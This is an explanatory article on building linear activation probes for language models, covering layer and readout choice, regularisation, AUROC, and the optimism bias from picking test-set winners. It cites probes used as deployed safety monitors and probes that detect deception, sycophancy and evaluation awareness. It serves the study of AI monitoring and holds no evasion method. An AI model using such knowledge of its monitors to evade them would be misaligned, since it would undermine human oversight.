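# Choosing a probe's layer and readout on a development split, and the risk of reporting test-set winners

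## What has to be chosen before a probe can be scored?

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a language model's internal activations to predict a property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true or a request is dangerous. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, on image-recognition networks. Interpretability researchers now use them to study what information a model's activations contain. Developers use them as monitors because the model already computes the activations when it runs, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and this work informed the probes Google DeepMind has since deployed in its Gemini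 models.

A probe's builders must choose which layer to take activations from, which token or tokens to use, and how strongly to regularize the probe's weights, all of which affect its score. They usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best, so they must also choose which data to use for that comparison.

### One vector per token per layer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the activation of a token at a layer as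 the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer.

The result is a grid with one vector for every token at every layer. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, studied Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, so a text of 18 tokens yields 648 vectors. Attention in models of this kind is causal, which means that a token's vector can draw on that token and earlier ones, but not on later ones (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*). The vector at the last token can therefore reflect the entire text, while the vector at the third token can reflect only the first three tokens.

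The same layer number can refer to vectors one layer apart in different papers. Sadeghi and Becker count layers from 0, while Di Cicco's numbering runs up to 36 in a 36-layer model. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, uses the vectors that enter a layer, while others use those that leave it.

### From a vector to a probability

A linear probe takes one such vector and computes

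p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, and b is a single number, the bias. The dot product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, and p is the probability that the probe assigns to the positive label, for instance "true".

Training looks for the w and b that give the correct labels high probability, with a penalty on large weights. In the form that *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses, it minimises

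−(1/N) Σ log p(correct label of example i) + α‖w‖²

where N is the number of training examples and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The number α is the regularisation strength. It matters because labelled examples are often scarce next to the size of the vectors: Di Cicco had 444 programming tasks and 2,560 dimensions. Many different w can then classify the training data perfectly, and α controls how strongly training prefers the smaller ones. (Some software asks for C instead, which works the other way round: a small C means a strong penalty.)

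A difference-of-means probe takes less compute than a fitted probe because it requires no fitting. Its w is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. It has no α, but it still needs a layer and a token to take the activation from.

### Which tokens the probe receives

Take the excerpt "Pluto is a planet." with the question "Is that true?" after it, and suppose the model answers "No, a dwarf planet." Counting every word and punctuation mark as one token, the excerpt fills positions 1 to 5 and the question positions 6 to 9. Chat software then inserts formatting tokens before the answer. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three: a marker that closes the user's turn, a marker that names the assistant's role, and a newline. They occupy positions 10 to 12 here, and the answer fills positions 13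 to 18. (Real formats also put markers before the excerpt, which the count leaves out.)

The readout is the token position, or the rule for pooling over positions, used to reduce these vectors to one vector or one score. Usage varies, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses "readout function" for the linear step after pooling. The common readouts at a given layer use the following vectors.

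| Readout | Positions | What goes into the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 12 | One vector, from just before the answer starts |
| Last response token | 18 | One vector, from the end of the answer |
| Mean pooling over the excerpt | 1–5 | The average of five vectors |
| Mean pooling over the response | 13–18 | The average of six vectors |
| Max pooling over the response | 13–18 | The largest of six values, separately in each dimension |

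The last prompt token in this example is a newline. It can carry information about Pluto because causal attention feeds information from earlier tokens into that position, and the model computes the first word of its answer from there. Di Cicco uses this readout to predict, before the model writes any code, whether that code will pass its tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also uses the final token after the chat formatting by default.

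Mean pooling over the excerpt draws on different information, because the question comes after positions 1 to 5 and cannot affect those five vectors. Readouts over the response draw on the model's own words as well. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) has the model generate 128 tokens and compares the last token's vector with the average of all 128, excluding the prompt.

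Taking a mean over tokens requires choosing which tokens to include. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, and marked which tokens each probe could use. In their sample deception pair, only 7 of 56 tokens count, because the instructions at the top contain the word "honest" or "deceptive" and a probe could read the label directly from them. For the high-stakes data, they dropped the formatting tokens, which made up 53% of a training text and were identical in both classes.

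Max pooling suits a signal that appears in only a few tokens, which an average would dilute. Hazenoot and colleagues note that it is also more sensitive to outliers. Other rules take the highest average over a sliding window or learn a weight for each token ("attention pooling"). In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compares 19 pooling rules and criticizes earlier work for typically fixing one without trying alternatives.

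A builder can pool the activations and then score the result, or score every token and then pool the scores. The order makes no difference for a mean if σ is applied last, because w · (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n equals (w · h₁ + … + w · hₙ)/n, but it can change the result for a maximum. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the weights are (1, −1). The token scores are 3 and −2, so the maximum score is 3. Taking the maximum in each dimension first gives (3, 2), which is neither token's vector, and its score is 1. Both readouts are called "max", but Hazenoot and colleagues take the maximum in each dimension before scoring, whereas *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) takes the maximum of the token scores.

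The same choice arises in training. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, points out that builders fit probes either to individual tokens or to a single vector for the text. The two methods generally produce different weights, even when the scoring formula is the same.

### Scoring the probe

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose a probe scores three true statements 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.55, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

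Accuracy is the share of examples that land on the correct side of a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the same probe gets four of six right, or 67%. With the threshold at 0.35, it gets five right, or 83%. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC for this reason, since no single threshold is comparable across different kinds of probe or across datasets. A working monitor still needs a threshold, which also has to be chosen. The system that Kramár and colleagues describe, for example, intervenes when the score exceeds a set value.

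Researchers normally divide labelled data into three splits. They fit the weights w and b on the training split, then compare alternatives on the development split, which is kept out of the fitting and which many papers call the validation set. Finally, they measure the best alternative on the test split. Hazenoot and colleagues divided 2,000 labelled sentences from company reports and news articles into 1,000 for training, 500 for development and 500 for testing. They used the pooling rule with the highest development accuracy in their comparisons on the test split.

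When data are scarce, cross-validation can replace a fixed development split. The builder divides the training data into, say, five parts, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used once for scoring. Bajwa and Poesio choose their layer this way.

The splits work only if they are separate. Kramár and colleagues put each prompt in only one split. Wiryadi, whose data are pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, keeps all the functions from a software project on the same side of every split, so that the probe is never evaluated on code it was trained on.

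### How many probes an ordinary study tries

A configuration is one combination of layer, readout and probe settings. Llama-3.1-8B, a commonly probed model, has 32 layers. Trying three readouts at each layer gives 96 configurations, and trying five regularisation strengths for each of those gives 480.

Published searches can be about this large. Wiryadi crosses layers with four pooling rules and three regularisation strengths, which would give 384 configurations if the sweep covered all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) has 480, from six training datasets and 80 layers, and keeps the best probe from each dataset. Di Cicco's search is much smaller, with 40 configurations from one readout, eight layers and five strengths. Trying different wordings around the text can multiply the total again. Hazenoot and colleagues tried between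 two and nine phrasings by hand for each model and topic.

Searches grow this large because they take so little compute. A single pass of the text through the model produces the activations for all layers and tokens, and each further configuration requires only a small fit. Hazenoot and colleagues needed about five minutes on one H100 GPU to fit and cross-validate a probe that uses nearly every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model.

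Some builders reduce even that work by tuning one choice at a time. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first finds the five best layers using a fixed classifier and readout, then tries three classifiers with three readouts on those layers. If the first pass covers every layer, an 80-layer model needs roughly 120 fits, compared with 720 for the full grid. This approach assumes that layers that work well with one readout will also work well with the others.

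### Settings that look like findings

A probe's layer and readout are hyperparameters, settings that the fitting procedure takes as given and that the builder picks by comparing scores. Di Cicco explicitly calls the layer a hyperparameter. Regularisation strength is also a hyperparameter, and nobody would present its best value as a discovery about a language model.

The layer chosen for a probe is easy to mistake for evidence of where the model represents something. Sometimes the layer profile, the curve of probe scores plotted against layer, is itself the object of study. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trains a separate probe at each of 32 layers to trace how a model works through a sum. Other papers use the selected layer both as a probe setting and as evidence about the model. Bajwa and Poesio select layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations, then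 interpret the order as a sign that more complex behaviours become readable later in the network. That may be right, but for deception the cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Layers 12 and 13 tied at 1.000, and the rule was to take the earliest of the best. A different rule for near-ties could have selected layer 20 for deception too.

A builder can avoid the search by fixing the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker did this for their main experiments, using a layer at about 0.44 of each model's depth. A builder who does search has to rank the configurations by their scores on labelled data, which can be either the development split or the test split. With 480 trained probes, the builder can score all of them on the development split, keep the best one, and report its score on the test split. Or the builder can score all 480 on the test split and report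 the score of the test-set winner, the probe that scores highest there.

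## How much do the layer and the readout change the result?

The choice of comparison data matters more when the 480 scores are further apart. In published comparisons, changing the readout has changed AUROC by anywhere from less than 0.01 to more than 0.25, and the best readout on one task can be the worst on another. Changing the layer makes a large difference near the start of the network and usually a much smaller one from the middle onwards.

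### Mean pooling or a single token

The largest gap comes from hallucination detection. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) built a probe for retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers a question from retrieved passages. The probe predicts whether the answer contains claims that the passages don't support. It uses activations from a second language model, the "observer", which reads the passages, the question and the finished answer. The paper tested four observers at seven layers each and compared mean pooling over the response with two single positions. Mean pooling had the highest AUROC in all 28 combinations of observer and layer, by at least 0.070.

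| Readout | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling over the response, best layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Mean pooling over the response, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last response token, best layer | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last prompt token, best layer | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

These scores come from five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 training examples, not from the test split. The same sweep selected each "best layer" and produced its score, so the scores may be slightly high, but this bias affects all three readouts and is unlikely to explain gaps of 0.1. On the 2,700 test answers, the final probes reach 0.879 to 0.894. Those probes use mean pooling and all 15,090 training examples, so their scores are not comparable with the single-token scores in the table.

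The 0.52 at the last prompt token is little evidence about where a model represents hallucination, because that token comes before the answer and its vector cannot reflect it. The dataset, RAGTruth, pairs each set of passages with answers from six models. The observer produces the same vector at that token for all six answers to a prompt, so the probe has to give them the same score whether or not the passages support them. The second-last response token is a fairer comparison because its vector can reflect nearly the whole answer. Mean pooling still scores 0.100 to 0.123 higher.

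Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token worked better, though by a much smaller margin where the alternative was mean pooling. They trained probes to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and positive from negative Yelp reviews, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed the probe directions from 2,944 answers and 1,000 reviews, and held out about the same number of each. For each readout, they used half of the held-out data to choose the regularisation strength and the other half to measure AUROC, so a lucky choice of strength does not inflate the result.

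In 12 comparisons with max or mean pooling, the last token scored significantly higher in 8 and never significantly lower. Six of those 8 were against max pooling, which scored 0.043 to 0.101 lower. The other two were against mean pooling on truthfulness, where the last token scored 0.016 higher in Llama and 0.013 higher in Gemma. On sentiment, mean pooling scored 0.006 to 0.015 higher in all three models, but none of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

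For max pooling, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction at the last token and then used it to score every token. They point out that the result shows only that a last-token direction transfers badly to other positions. A direction fitted on all the tokens might have done better, but they did not fit one.

In an EleutherAI experiment with probes at three layers of Gemma 2B and three of Gemma 2 2B, the better readout depended on the dataset. Mean pooling was generally more accurate on a group of datasets from an earlier project, MOSAIC, which includes news topics, banking queries, product reviews and jailbreak prompts. The last token was generally more accurate on datasets from another project, Neurons in a Haystack. EleutherAI tuned the regularisation by cross-validation and tested on a separate 20% of each dataset. It published the results as scatter plots without accuracies or sample sizes,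 so it's hard to say how large either advantage was.

The best readout can even change between tasks in the same model. Bajwa and Poesio tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using data from outside the training distribution. On 2,984 conversations with high or low stakes, logistic regression with mean pooling reached an AUROC of 0.774, while the two last-token probes reached 0.687 and 0.686. For sycophancy, tested on 1,000 exchanges about arithmetic, a last-token probe had the highest AUROC, 0.879, and the two mean-pooled probes had the lowest. The layer for each behaviour was chosen with a mean-pooled probe, which if anything favours mean pooling and so makes the last-token result on sycophancy more convincing.

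Their deception results also depend on how they fitted the probe. Across 796 test examples, the last token gave 0.696 with a difference-of-means probe but only 0.571 with logistic regression. Mean pooling with logistic regression gave 0.722. With logistic regression alone, the two readouts therefore differ by 0.15, but most of that gap disappears if each readout can use the better of the two fitting methods.

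Regularisation can matter as much as the readout. Rathmayr and colleagues measured its effect on their test split, with mean pooling and a fixed layer for each observer. Probes with the software's default penalty scored 0.786 to 0.851. Probes scored 0.886 to 0.900 when the researchers chose the penalty from 11 values using only training data. A comparison of readouts at one untuned penalty could therefore partly measure which readout overfits more at that penalty.

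### From early layers to late ones

Layer effects look more regular, at least in the models that Sadeghi and Becker studied. They repeated their probes at ten depths, from one-eighth to seven-eighths of the way through each network. They also added a third task, with 4,000 factual questions, where a probe at the last prompt token predicts whether none of the model's six answers will contain the correct one. From three-eighths of the depth onwards, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 between layers for any given model and task. Earlier layers could be far worse. On the third task, Gemma's probe scored 0.650 at layer 6 and 0.937 at layer 24.

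The table shows part of the sweep for Llama, which has 32 layers. The last column is about steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to change its output.

| Layer | Truthfulness, AUROC | Whether a correct answer is missing, AUROC | Effect of steering towards truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.782 | −0.016 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.902 | 0.455 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.915 | 0.333 |
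| 20 | 0.948 | 0.919 | 0.065 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.011 |

On the third task, a search for the best layer would select layer 28, twice as deep as the layer 14 that Sadeghi and Becker used, for a gain of 0.006. The 95% intervals for the two layers overlap (0.906 to 0.923 and 0.913 to 0.929), so the data give little reason to prefer either. (A flat layer profile can also arise when something in the prompt gives the label away.)

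Layers with nearly equal AUROC can differ greatly in how well they work for steering. For the steering column, Sadeghi and Becker added the difference-of-means direction at one-tenth of the activation's length and measured how much the model's log-likelihood shifted towards the true answer and away from the best false one. Layers 10 and 20 have almost the same AUROC for truthfulness, 0.946 and 0.948, but steering at layer 10 had seven times the effect. A builder could therefore use either layer for a detector, but layer 10 is the better choice for steering.

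Hallucination detection also worked best near the middle of the network. In Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments with mean pooling, reading the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08. They tested only the upper half of each network, and the best layer for Llama was the lowest one they tried, so an even lower layer may work better.

The best layer can also depend on the readout. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tests whether activations distinguish benchmark prompts from ordinary user requests in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Its probes are difference-of-means directions from 16 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt describing real use and one describing an evaluation. The test used 100 benchmark prompts and 100 user requests, resampled ten times. At the last prompt token, every model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7, although these layers were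 picked using the same test scores.

In five of the models, the signal was strongest in the middle or later layers. In Nemotron3-49B, AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that. Averaging the probe's score over all prompt tokens showed a difference from the middle layers onwards, but with an AUROC of about 0.3. The probe ranked the two groups the wrong way round, so this mean readout would have done worse than chance as a ready-made detector. Reversing the sign would give 0.7, but a builder would need labels from this benchmark to know that, because the two benchmarks used for calibration supported the original sign.

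Builders who tune the layer and readout one at a time can miss the best combination. Someone who first searched Nemotron's layers with the last token would keep the earliest few, compare readouts only there, and miss the signal in the middle layers. The order of tuning would have mattered less in the hallucination study, since mean pooling performed best at every layer.

"Last prompt token" also leaves some room for choice, because several formatting tokens separate the user's message from the answer. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B would refuse a request, using 512 requests, half of them for developing the method. They compared the end of the user's turn with the end of the assistant prefix, the formatting that introduces the answer (roughly positions 10 and 12 in the Pluto example). They chose the end of the prefix, which is the last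 prompt token, and then selected the layers with the highest AUROC, 22 in Llama and 25 in Qwen.

### Why one readout beats another

A simplified calculation shows when averaging should help. Suppose a probe scores each of n tokens separately, and the scores vary randomly with standard deviation σ. The property that the probe looks for raises the score by δ at k of the n tokens. Averaging then raises the text's score by kδ/n. If the random variation is independent between tokens, averaging also shrinks its standard deviation to σ/√n. The gap between the classes, measured in standard deviations, is

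- mean pooling: (k/√n) · (δ/σ)
- last token, if it is one of the k: δ/σ

Mean pooling therefore separates the classes better than the last token when k is larger than √n. For a response of 16 tokens with δ equal to σ and normally distributed scores, the last token alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. Mean pooling gives more than 0.99 if all 16 tokens carry the signal, but 0.57 if only the last token does. The two readouts give the same AUROC when four tokens, including the last, carry the signal.

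Real tokens share a context and their vectors tend to vary together, so averaging removes less noise than it would if they were independent. If any two tokens' scores have a correlation of 0.5, mean pooling over 16 informative tokens gives about 0.83, and it needs about 12 informative tokens to beat the last token. The same readout could therefore win on one dataset and lose on another that differs only in how much of each text is relevant.

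Bajwa and Poesio explain their results roughly as follows. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the whole situation, so evidence should appear in many tokens. But the replies in their sycophancy data follow a template ("I believe the city of Bishkek is in..."), and usually only the final word shows whether the model has gone along with the user's mistake. Averaging dilutes that word's signal with tokens that are the same in both classes.

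There is some indirect evidence for the dilution account. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, scored 0.974 on sycophancy data like its training data, almost the same as the best last-token probe at 0.976. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's claim. This is consistent with dilution, but one example is not enough to establish it. A direct test would be to lengthen the template, keep the final word the same, and check whether mean pooling gets worse.

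Pooling may detect hallucinations better than the last-token readout because an unsupported claim can appear anywhere in an answer, and a token near the end may retain little trace of it. Rathmayr and colleagues measured the advantage of pooling but didn't test this explanation. RAGTruth marks the unsupported words, so a researcher could check whether the last-token readout does worse when those words come early. Rathmayr and colleagues also left the passages and the question out of the average, because faithful and unfaithful answers to the same prompt share those tokens and including them would dilute the difference. Mean pooling also holds up on reviews, and Sadeghi and Becker suggest this may be because sentiment runs through the whole text.

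The argument for probing the last token is that causal attention lets it draw on the whole text. Miao and colleagues provide some causal evidence that this position affects refusals, more clearly in Qwen than in Llama. They estimated how emotional wording shifts the activations towards refusal, then reversed that shift only at the end of the assistant prefix. Refusals of harmless emotional requests fell from 21.35% to 18.75% in Llama and from 22.91% to 17.97% in Qwen. A random change of the same size to the activations reduced refusals by 1.82 percentage points in each model, so less than one point of the drop in Llama was specific to reversing the shift. The experiment doesn't show that a probe at this position would beat one at the end of the user's turn, because it intervened at only one position.

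Nemotron's odd profile has no tested explanation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* suggests that the model's later training may have spread the signal more thinly across the prompt. This could explain why the last token loses the signal after the early layers, but not why the averaged signal changes sign between benchmarks.

EleutherAI found mixed results for attention probes, which learn their own token weights and so might remove the need to choose a readout based on where the evidence sits. An attention probe with eight sets of token weights mostly beat mean pooling on the MOSAIC datasets, but one with a single set sometimes lost to it. On Neurons in a Haystack, the eight-set probe was not clearly better than the last-token readout, even though an attention probe can reproduce that readout by putting all its weight on the final token. It may sometimes miss the better solution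 because it has to learn the token weights from the same labelled examples, but EleutherAI did not isolate the cause.

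## Why does the best test score overstate a probe?

A test score is partly luck, because a different sample of test texts would have given a somewhat different number. A builder who keeps the probe with the highest test score tends to pick one that was lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true performance. Optimism is the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true performance. It depends mainly on how noisy the scores are, how many configurations the builder compares, and how similar those configurations are.

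### Performance plus noise

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) defines the bias of a performance estimate as its expected value minus the true value. The test score of a single probe has zero bias if the builder fixed that probe before looking at the test split. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (Guan, 2018) points out that each model's error on held-out data is unbiased by itself, but the lowest of several such errors is biased.

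To see why, write the test score of configuration j as

T_j = θ_j + ε_j

Here θ_j is configuration j's true performance, the score it would get on an unlimited supply of texts like those in the test split. The noise ε_j comes from the particular texts in the split and averages zero. Let b be the configuration with the best true performance and t the one with the highest test score.

By definition, T_t is at least as high as T_b on every possible test split, so its average is at least θ_b. But θ_b is at least as high as θ_t, because b is the best configuration. Putting these together gives

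E[T_t] ≥ θ_b ≥ E[θ_t]

where E means the average over possible test splits. The winner's score is therefore too high on average as an estimate of the winner's own performance. It is also too high as an estimate of what the best configuration can do. The only exception is when the same configuration always wins. This argument doesn't assume that the noise is normal or that the scores are independent, but it also doesn't give the size of the bias.

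### How large the optimism is

The size of the overstatement is easiest to calculate when all K configurations are equally good and their scores have independent, normal noise with standard deviation s. The winner is then the configuration with the largest of K random errors. Its expected error is s · m(K), where m(K) is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal values. The value of m(K) is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.54 for ten, and about 2.5 for 96.

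McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use the approximation

m(K) ≈ Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K)

where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the standard normal curve that has the stated probability below it. For K = 96 this gives 2.56, slightly above the exact 2.49. They chose this version because it errs on the side of caution.

Probe scores are rarely independent, because the builder normally scores every configuration on the same texts. If those texts are unusually hard, all the scores fall. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) notes that in model selection generally, sharing test items typically makes the noise in the scores positively correlated, while giving each candidate its own items makes it independent.

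A standard way to handle equal correlation, which *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection* (2018) uses for a different problem, is to split each value into a shared part and an individual part. For the test scores this gives

ε_j = s · (√r · W + √(1 − r) · Z_j)

where r is the correlation between any two scores, W is a standard normal value common to all configurations, and Z_j is a separate one for each. W raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount, so it has no effect on which configuration wins, and it averages zero. Only the individual part contributes to the bias:

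optimism = s · √(1 − r) · m(K)

Suppose every configuration has a true accuracy of 0.75 and the test split has 200 texts. Then s = √(0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.031. If the 96 configurations from three readouts at 32 layers had independent scores, the optimism would be 0.076, so the builder would report an accuracy of about 0.826 for a probe that is right 75% of the time. If the scores had a correlation of 0.9, the optimism would fall to 0.024. It would also fall to 0.024 if the scores were independent but the test split were ten times larger, because both changes divide the noise that differs between configurations by √10.

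The table gives the optimism for other searches, with the same accuracy and 200 test texts.

| Configurations | m(K) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 96 | 2.49 | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.024 |
| 480 | 3.02 | 0.093 | 0.065 | 0.029 |

Once a search is large, adding configurations increases the bias slowly. Going from 96 to 480 configurations raises it by about a fifth. McLatchie and Vehtari saw the same pattern in simulations, where the bias grew quickly up to about ten models and more slowly after that. For a large search, making the test split five times larger therefore reduces the bias much more than trying a fifth as many configurations.

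Two probes' accuracies on the same texts are averages over the same items, so the correlation r between the accuracies equals the correlation between the probes' right and wrong answers across texts. If both probes have an accuracy of 0.75 and r is 0.9, exactly one of them is right on 3.75% of texts, which is 7 or 8 texts out of 200. If r were zero, exactly one would be right on 75 of the 200.

Neighbouring layers could plausibly be that similar, since each layer only adds to the vectors it receives. But 0.9 is an assumption, and it's probably too high for an entire search, because a last-token probe at layer 4 and a mean-pooled probe at layer 28 are likely to disagree more often. A builder who has saved every probe's answers can measure the correlations directly. Guan similarly estimates the covariance between models from a table of each model's loss on each item.

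Correlation also means that the winner's score is sometimes too low. With 96 configurations and r = 0.9, it would fall below the winner's true accuracy in about one study in five, because the test texts as a whole are sometimes unusually hard.

Normal noise is a reasonable assumption for an average over 200 texts, but the assumption matters. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* quotes a limit for independent scores with identically distributed noise of any shape. For 96 candidates, that limit works out at 6.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for normal noise. The formula also works approximately for AUROC, with the standard error of the AUROC in place of s, but it is less reliable when scores are close to 1, because noise can't raise them much further.

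### A published example with 50 candidates

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example we can use to check the formula. Its 50 candidate pipelines each have a true accuracy of about 86%, and its test set has 200 cases. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.0245 and m(50) is 2.25, so for independent scores the formula predicts an optimism of 5.5 percentage points and a winning score of 91.5%.

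Baygin and colleagues use the binomial distribution to calculate the expected winning score exactly, and get 91.2%. The formula slightly overestimates this score because an accuracy of 86% has less room to vary upwards than downwards, so very high scores are rarer than the normal curve implies.

In Baygin and colleagues' illustration, the winner scores 92.0% on the reused test set, and the pipeline chosen without that set scores 86.0% on 200 untouched cases. They made up both scores for teaching rather than simulating them, so the six-point gap is not separate evidence for the formula, although the 91.2% is a real check on it.

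In their example, the confidence interval for the winner's accuracy runs from 88.0% to 95.5%, which excludes the true value of 86%. They computed it by repeatedly resampling the test cases for the winning pipeline. This accounts for the noise in one pipeline's score, but not for selecting the luckiest of 50 pipelines.

### Clear winners and flat profiles

The formula gives the largest possible optimism for a given s, r and K, because it assumes that luck alone decides the winner. If the configurations differ in quality, a better one may win without having the largest noise.

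Suppose one configuration has a true accuracy of 0.90 and the other 95 have 0.75. Even with independent noise, the highest test score among the 95 would average only about 0.826. The best configuration would win almost every time, whether noise raised or lowered its score, so its reported score would average about 0.90, and choosing among all 96 configurations on the test split would introduce almost no bias.

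Most searches lie somewhere between these extremes. If the true accuracies are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation τ, and the noise is independent, then

optimism = m(K) · s²/√(s² + τ²)

The winner has the highest sum of true accuracy and luck. Luck accounts for s²/(s² + τ²) of the variance in that sum, so on average it accounts for the same fraction of the winner's lead over the mean score. When τ is zero, the earlier formula for independent scores gives the optimism. When the true accuracies vary as much as the noise does, the optimism is 29% lower than that formula gives.

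Guan simulated both of these cases with 30 models and 100 validation items, and the selected model's error was clearly too low in each. In another set of simulations, Guan tuned a classifier by cross-validation on 100 examples with ten features. When the features were unrelated to the labels, the selected error averaged 45.6%, although the true error was 50%. When all ten features were informative, it averaged 7.1%, against a true error of 9%. Differences between the settings can't explain the whole drop in bias from 4.4 points to 1.9, because an error rate near 9% is also less noisy than one near 50%. With 100 examples, the standard deviation is about 2.9 points instead of 5.

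McLatchie and Vehtari varied how good the best candidate was. They fitted up to 100 regression models to 100 data points, and only one of the models contained a useful predictor. With 100 models, the bias was large enough to matter until that predictor explained about 9% of the variance in the outcome. Beyond that point, the useful model stood out and the bias shrank.

Choosing the layer and choosing the readout can therefore inflate a probe's best test score by very different amounts. In Rathmayr and colleagues' hallucination study, mean pooling clearly scored best at every layer, so luck had little influence on the choice of readout. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the middle and later layers scored so similarly that, on a small test split, the top layer would depend largely on noise.

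If the profile is flat, so that all the layers are about equally good, choosing the wrong one makes the probe almost no worse. The main error is in the score that the builder reports for the probe.

### Why the bias doesn't require training on test data

Choosing the probe with the best test score inflates that score, even if none of the probes trained on the test texts. If 96 "probes" guess at random on 200 texts, half of them true and half false, the best one will score about 0.588 on average. On another 200 texts, that same guesser will average 0.5. The difference comes entirely from using the test labels to choose which guesser to keep.

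Cawley and Talbot (2010) demonstrated the effect with real classifiers in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They trained classifiers on one fixed set of 256 points, using a grid of values for two hyperparameters, and compared them on 100 different validation sets of 64 new points each. Averaged over the 100 sets, the validation error at each point on the grid was close to the true error. But the lowest error within each set was "strongly biased".

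They attribute this to the variance of the scores used for selection. Even an unbiased score can lead to a poor choice if it varies a lot between samples, because the search picks whichever setting happens to suit the current sample. With 256 validation points instead of 64, the selected settings clustered more closely around the best ones.

The same noise can also lead to a worse choice. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that has one scaling parameter for all input features with a more flexible version that has one for each feature. With perfect tuning, the flexible version could never do worse. On the 13-feature "heart" dataset, it improved the selection score, cross-validated squared error, from 42.6 to 37.0, but its test error rate was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version. The simpler version had a significantly lower test error on most of their 13 datasets. Tuning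 a continuous parameter for every feature gives far more freedom than choosing among 96 probes, so the loss of accuracy in a probe search should usually be smaller.

The winning score on a development split is also too high, for the same reason, so a builder needs separate data to measure the chosen probe. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how large this bias can be when data are scarce. They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and no difference between the two classes, so no classifier could do better than 50% error. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the lowest cross-validated error.

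That error averaged 37.8% for the kind of classifier with one setting to tune and 41.7% for the kind with two. On 20,000 new samples, the tuned classifiers were wrong half the time, as expected. The original estimate was over 20 points too low in more than a fifth of the datasets.

Varma and Simon also give a simple argument for this. Suppose K settings are equally good and their estimated errors are independent, each equally likely to fall above or below the true error. The chance that at least one falls below is 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 99.9% for ten settings. The chance is lower when the estimates are correlated. Cross-validation has other biases that can go in either direction, but selection always biases the estimated error downward.

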